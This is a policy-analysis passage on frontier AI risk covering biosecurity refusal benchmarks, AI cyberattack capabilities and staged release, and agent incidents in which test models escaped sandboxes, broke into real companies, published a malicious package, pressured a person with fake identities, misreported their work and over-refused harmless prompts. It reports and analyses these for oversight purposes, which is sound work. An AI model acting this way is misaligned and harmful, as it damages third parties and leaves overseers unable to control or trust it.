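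The same reasoning now applies to more capable models and a higher level of danger. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged it to be below the company's threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reaches the same two conclusions and notes persistent weaknesses that limit how well the model can replace scarce experts. The company applied expanded biological safeguards anyway. OpenAI still rates its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, High in this area, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

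These are companies' judgements about their own products, and outsiders can check them only in part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests, which others would struggle to repeat. Anthropic also updated its threshold for novel weapons between the findings on Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the two findings may not be strictly comparable.

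Developers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. A simulation can show whether a model can plan and adjust a series of experiments, but not how often real experiments would fail for reasons the simulation leaves out.

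### Which models refuse

The risk from a potentially dangerous model depends heavily on whether it refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models from ten developers, using 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists. A public chatbot should refuse 398 of the prompts, some because the information could contribute to a catastrophe and others because only verified researchers should have it. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though many are close to what it should refuse.

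The SecureBio team put each prompt to each model ten times. Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ran from 5.6% to 96.4%.

| Model | Weights | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% | About 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open | 47.1% | About 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | About 98–100% |

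None of the open-weight models tested refused even half of the hazardous prompts, and users can train those refusals away, which widens the practical gap with closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. A closed model's safeguards may therefore only delay an attacker by months, which makes the case for strict duties on closed models alone much weaker.

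An attacker doesn't need to try many models either. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95.2% of the hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised this only to 97.5%. The graders checked whether a model supplied what the prompt asked for, but not whether the answer was correct or usable. The test also used single, direct questions, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model would still refuse someone determined to trick it.

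Models that strictly refuse hazardous prompts can also refuse harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly ones near the boundary. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. But between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its refusals of harmless ones barely increased.

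Gemini's change came from a new filter around the model. Such filters can become stricter or looser after release, so a safety report published on release day can soon be out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) records that Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Over one week, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones.

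A filter can also hide a weakness in the model behind it. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version refused every request with the filters on, so a tester who saw the model only in that form would have missed the problem.

### Agents that operate specialised tools

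Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions. Biologists also use specialised AI tools trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures. These tools can predict what a change to a gene will do or propose new designs, but they are usually hard for an outsider to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 31, 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, considers what happens when an AI agent operates them instead.

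The brief separates two dangers. Agents could lower the barrier to entry by choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting the results, which would give novices access to existing abilities. They could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design something worse than they otherwise could. The novice trials are evidence only about the first danger. Nobody has published a comparable trial of how much agents help a skilled team, and perhaps nobody will, for ethical reasons.

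The brief draws on conversations with experts and doesn't estimate how likely either danger is. It cites tests in which agents already had some of the component abilities and could select and operate biological tools at a basic level. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. The tools rebuilt by a version of the model without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the originals' performance. This result weakens the case for controlling a dangerous tool by restricting who can download it.

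Designing a harmful agent on a computer is still far from making it. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts a well-known demonstration in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules, and it proposed 40,000 in six hours. An attacker would still have had to find out which of them worked and then make one.

The Forum argues that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends additional controls on the agent, the surrounding software and the suppliers of synthetic DNA. These controls would also help address a gap in the tiered laws. Laws for frontier models cover the agent but usually not the specialised tools it uses, because those tools generally need far less than 10^26 operations to train.

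### The sceptics' case

MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions adequate. Their best argument is that a chatbot's instructions will not be enough if making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and struggle to write down.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. A novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while an expert's judgement about an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic techniques, and that even high-school students learn these quickly. The laboratory trial supports their argument on cell culture, which more than half the novices managed without AI. But about 94% of the novices failed to complete the whole sequence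 in eight weeks with a stocked laboratory, which counts against it. Tacit knowledge still looks like a real barrier, though a lower one for somebody with a year to practise and a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Attackers also have to obtain materials, and better advice does little to help them do so. They may need a supplier to sell something that it should refuse to sell. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that a state programme mostly has to be deterred. The need for materials is a strong argument for controlling them, but a weaker one for leaving models unregulated, because it protects people only if the controls work. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, but campaigners were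 still calling for mandatory checks in June 2026. Rules for models also give some protection if a supplier makes a mistake.

Sceptics also argue that very few people want to cause a pandemic, and that those who do are seldom capable of it. The historical record supports this, but some people may never try because they expect to fail, so models that raised the chance of success could also increase the number of attempts. With the invented figures above, 20 attempts in a decade at a 0.1% chance each give 0.02 expected successes. If models tripled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the figure would be 0.18, nine times as high.

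There is little public evidence about who is trying to build biological weapons. According to Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Research of this kind can have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. But these scientists already had much of the skill that the novices in the trials lacked.

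## Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, unlike biological attacks, which are extremely rare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the global cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but says the figure is hard to estimate. The concern about AI is how much it adds to this problem, and whether it makes rare, very destructive attacks more likely. The evidence is better than in biology, because testers can let a model attack a practice network without endangering anybody.

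### How AI changes an attack

All large programs contain mistakes. A mistake that lets an outsider do things the program's makers never intended is called a vulnerability. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which turns the vulnerability into something useful, such as control of the machine. The attacker then usually has to move through a network in many steps, gaining access to more accounts and computers, before reaching the data or equipment they want.

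An AI model can help at each stage of a cyberattack. It can read code that nobody has had time to check, and write and test exploits. Working as an agent, it can carry out the steps in turn, using the result of each to choose the next. An attacker who gets this to work once can run hundreds of copies, including against targets that were previously too small to be worth a skilled hacker's time.

### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview

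In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it declined to release to the public because of its cyber abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared its ability to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits with that of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

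The model also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines remotely. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are stronger evidence than the company's own. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On shorter expert-level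 exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI soon received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed the simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

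These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model was also given access to the network before the attacks began. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests that went wrong.

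AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the new models complete nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

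Newer models appear to be more capable of cyberattacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 tasks on it by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If the two set-ups were similar, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic now sells generally with filters, is well ahead of Mythos Preview, which it withheld in April.

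### How much better models have become at finding flaws

The evidence for a jump in AI capabilities is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations searching their own software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

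The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that Mythos's supposed superiority at finding vulnerabilities is "just not true", and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check.

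The sceptics may well be right about finding flaws, but Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

### Use by criminals and states

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a few of the targets. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented login details, which made more work for the attackers.

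Those attackers used models much weaker than Mythos Preview, and neither report described damage anywhere near $1 billion. Anthropic could see the attacks because they ran through Anthropic accounts. It would not have seen them if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, so public reports probably undercount the use of AI in cyberattacks.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). This is weak evidence that AI is of little use to attackers, because the count covers flaws that defenders found and reported, and an attacker who found a flaw with AI would have no reason to report it.

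### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview also found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that the model found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

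The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. HAWK's designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but compact keys were much of its appeal. They withdrew HAWK instead, and Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, presents this as a success for the review process.

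The attack on HAWK is strong evidence of the model's ability but very weak evidence of harm. Nobody was using HAWK, so no attacker could have gained anything by breaking it, and the attack doesn't work on the other candidates. Experts had also broken earlier candidates, one of them in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic's second result, on the widely used AES cipher, was even further from practical use. It applied to a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling and still needed an impossible amount of data.

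The AES result shows that such work can take longer to check than to produce. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

### Why cyber risk is harder to sort into tiers

Developers can try to keep dangerous biology out of a model by removing certain papers from its training data, but similar filtering would not keep a model from learning to attack software. Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos Preview specifically for such attacks. Its abilities came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made it better at repairing software. Any very good programming model is therefore likely to fall in the top tier for cyber risk.

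Defenders also need the same dangerous skills that attackers use. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. A company hired to test a bank's security has to attack the bank, whereas most biologists never need to know how to make a weapon. The bank's permission separates the company from a criminal, but a model usually can't verify that permission.

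The total damage from cyberattacks is also a poor guide to whether they count as a catastrophe under California's law, because most attacks are small. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. If that is right and AI raised the cost by 10%, victims would lose another $50 billion a year, but as with scattered fraud, none of that loss would necessarily count as a catastrophe.

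Whether a single cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage depends heavily on what it hits. In 2017, Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It reached companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, according to a White House estimate. The same malware on one isolated office network might have cost a few thousand dollars. A developer can measure whether a model can build an exploit, but not how many companies will depend on the software that the exploit targets.

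### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages over attackers, since they can search their own code for flaws before they publish it and can spend more than most criminals. Carlini and colleagues point out that automated testing tools once caused similar alarm and are now a standard part of defence. They expect AI to favour defenders eventually, but warn that attackers could gain more in the short term.

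A simple calculation shows why both could be true. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the defenders fix 50 flaws, the chance is still 92%. It falls to 40% when 10 flaws remain, and to 5% when one remains. Most of the benefit comes near the end, so the early months of a large repair effort may bring little extra safety.

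This assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and fixing those first would protect people sooner. VulnCheck notes that about 1,650 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates, and argues that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find it. The next person to find it may be an attacker.

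Software flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. By November 2, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, but Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic also counts fixes by maintainers who never replied to its report, while VulnCheck does not. The higher figure is probably better.

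In May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to Openwall (2026). Since then the share fixed has doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports were only days old in November, and not all of the flaws matter. Contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of an early sample of 198. But Cornelißen cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Many maintainers are volunteers, and those who maintain curl have stopped accepting private reports of minor flaws because of what they call an "avalanche".

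The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run looks convincing for major browsers and operating systems, which well-funded companies repair and update automatically. It is much weaker for neglected open-source projects and for old industrial equipment that nobody updates.

### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic's answer was staged release, in which a developer gives a model to defenders before anyone else. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair the most widely used systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic says that participants verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Outsiders can't see how many of these the partners fixed, because companies often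 repair their own products quietly. The slow progress in open-source software may therefore understate what the project achieved.

In October Anthropic turned this into a standing programme with three levels of access for approved users. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organisations. The company tested the levels on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 attack tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access.

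So the filters distinguish between users, at least on these tasks. The weak point is the vetting, because a criminal who steals an approved company's account gets its level of access. Defenders can also lose access suddenly, as they did in June 2026 when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Open-weight models limit how long the head start lasts, since their developers can't vet users or withdraw access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

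If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the same 4 to 7 months, they would have matched its April abilities between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models can repeat so large a jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models follow the trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would catch up between March and June 2027. The head start would therefore be between 4 and 14 months. In the first seven months, open-source maintainers released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

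A released fix protects only the people who install it. Faster repairs would therefore improve staged release more than a longer list of flaws would. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, including patching. An installed repair keeps working after open-weight models catch up.

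## Autonomous agents and loss of control

The attacks described so far begin with a person who wants to do harm. An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for, because it chooses its own steps. A developer turns a model into an agent by connecting it to a program that can carry out actions, such as typing a command or opening a web page. The model keeps choosing actions until it ends the task, the time or money runs out, or a person steps in. An agent can take thousands of actions without anyone reading them.

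### Misuse, recklessness and subversion

Lawmakers tend to treat three different problems as one. In misuse, a person directs an agent to do harm, as when a criminal used Claude Code to extort money from organisations. In recklessness, an agent pursues its assigned task by harmful means that nobody wanted. In subversion, an agent works against the people supervising it, for example by hiding what it has done or resisting shutdown.

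A developer can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are and training models to refuse harmful requests. Clear limits and better training help against recklessness. Subversion is the hardest to deal with, because an agent with the goal of avoiding correction would have a reason to behave well during tests.

The categories in California's SB 53 don't line up neatly with these problems.

| Problem | Route to a catastrophe under SB 53 | Most relevant incidents that a developer must report |
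|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with a weapon, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the agent carries out unsupervised | Harm from a catastrophe |
| Recklessness | An unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; arguably, evading control | Harm from a catastrophe, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone |
| Subversion | Evading the control of the developer or user | As for recklessness, plus deceiving the developer to get around its controls |

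Under SB 53, deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define loss of control, so lawyers could disagree about whether the term covers an agent that harms strangers while doing its assigned task. That question would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, which would drop the injury condition.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

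On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

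All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information (the flag) on a practice machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, a security company in San Francisco, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had turned off its usual filters against hacking, as is normal in such tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

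In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times. Meanwhile, it kept looking for the flag and got into an outside organisation's machine, where it collected login details, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information.

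Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its practice target without success for most of the session, then found a real company with nearly the same name. In four runs, the model identified the company as real but mistakenly treated it as part of the exercise. Across these runs it obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of the company's data, and in the most aggressive one it also deleted a user's account.

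A test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, where it downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

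Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that the fictional company's staff would install but that didn't exist yet. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to open an account and thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually found a free email service and published the package.

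Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security companies that check new packages. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

### Why the models discounted the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it). It changed its mind in September, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had relied too much on the models' own accounts of what they believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

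The best evidence of bias comes from showing the same facts to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results the model had received probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

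Committing to a plan seems to have made the model less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether this was possible. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% some 180 actions later, and was near zero when the model published the package.

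Reminders lost their effect quickly too. An instruction to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Correcting the bias might not have been enough. The researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package. Recklessness therefore describes Mythos 5's behavior better than honest confusion does. For Opus 4.7, stronger evidence that the company was real made no difference, but an explicit notice that access was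 prohibited stopped it completely.

Anthropic found no single root cause. Much of the models' training takes place in simulated settings, which may teach them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The company had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released a version trained without them, which employees found more usable but did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake.

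None of this amounts to subversion, as Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the flag. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise, which is a weak sign that it adjusted its answers to its audience. Anthropic has given METR, an independent group that tests AI models, wide access to the records and to its staff so that it can conduct its own investigation.

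### The other developers, and the harm done

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. The AI Incident Database lists the model as reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, though Meta had not publicly confirmed this. Meta promised a report after its investigation.

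Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used login details it had found in a public repository. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

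ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that an agent in AISI's tests created fake online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in these tests. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The harm was small by the standards of catastrophic risk. Companies lost control of login details and personal data, and at least one user probably lost an account. The published accounts mention no injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. But the two companies that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions on their own, and an attacker with worse intentions could have done much more with the same access.

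SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report on any of the break-ins from Irregular's tests, since nobody was hurt and there is no evidence that the models deceived their developers. AISI's case might not qualify either, because the agent deceived an outsider rather than its developer. The public therefore depended on the companies to disclose the incidents voluntarily. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed its incidents on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

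### How long agents can work unaided

METR measures autonomy by task length, much as AISI does for hacking. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt each task about eight times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

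In February 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours, meaning that it would complete half of the tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon was only about one hour. On the same curve, it would complete about two-thirds of four-hour tasks and reach 95% only on tasks of about three minutes. An agent with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail often at much shorter tasks.

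The longest estimates are rough. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January, but only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 is also old by now. Mythos Preview later exceeded the trend in AISI's hacking tests, so the best current models can very probably complete longer tasks than these figures suggest.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent will keep trying. In three of the four Claude incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had lost its target or failed to find the flag. Low reliability therefore offers little protection, since an agent that can't finish its task may look for another way to do it.

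### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found related problems in a model meant for ordinary users. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help.

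*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

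Pressing ahead without permission is recklessness. The dishonesty is closer to subversion, because people can't correct an agent that misreports its actions, but a model can give a false report without planning to escape supervision. The cancellation shows that a company's own tests can catch these faults before release, that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost to avoid them, and that a more capable model can be less well behaved than its predecessor.

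### Early warnings or configuration errors

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, sees the OpenAI breach as mainly a failure of containment, which established security practice should handle. He draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. There is good evidence for this view, as Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

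Several of the remedies are simple. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and give explicit limits. It recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", because a model falsely told that it has no access may take this as a reason to think everything it finds is simulated. Letting a model give up may also help. When the researchers replayed the research model's run with permission to end an impossible task, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

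The configuration error explains how the models reached real companies, but not why they kept attacking after seeing signs that the companies were real. It doesn't explain the other cases, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Isolation is also of limited use once an agent is released, because many customers want it to use the internet. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the attacks, which is a reason to expect less trouble in ordinary use.

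It is less clear whether the danger grows with capability. Anthropic tested its models in simulated exercises that they could solve only by going outside the permitted limits, and in other programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of the test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
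| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models but behaved much better than Mythos 5, so greater capability does not always mean worse behaviour. It still took severely harmful actions somewhat more often than the two oldest models. The absolute rates are uncertain, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded the setting was simulated was right.

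Total harm could rise even if models behave better, because it depends on the number of runs, the share that go wrong and the damage each failure does. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the share of runs with a severely harmful action fell by a factor of about 2.5. If people ran three times as many agents, or each failure did three times the damage, the expected harm would still rise.

Better training is also an engineering problem, but an unusual one. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that let it earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's released models did. This suggests removing flawed exercises helps. But by spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged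 more than 10% of the exercises for problems.

The incidents are therefore better read as early warnings, though of recklessness and not of AI systems turning against their makers. Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots" and says training much more powerful models to behave reliably is an unsolved problem.

### How the incidents entered the case for binding rules

Members of Congress from both parties took up the incidents within weeks. In a letter of August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's containment of its models and its process for authorising tests with weaker safeguards. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)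 also quotes an OpenAI executive calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation".

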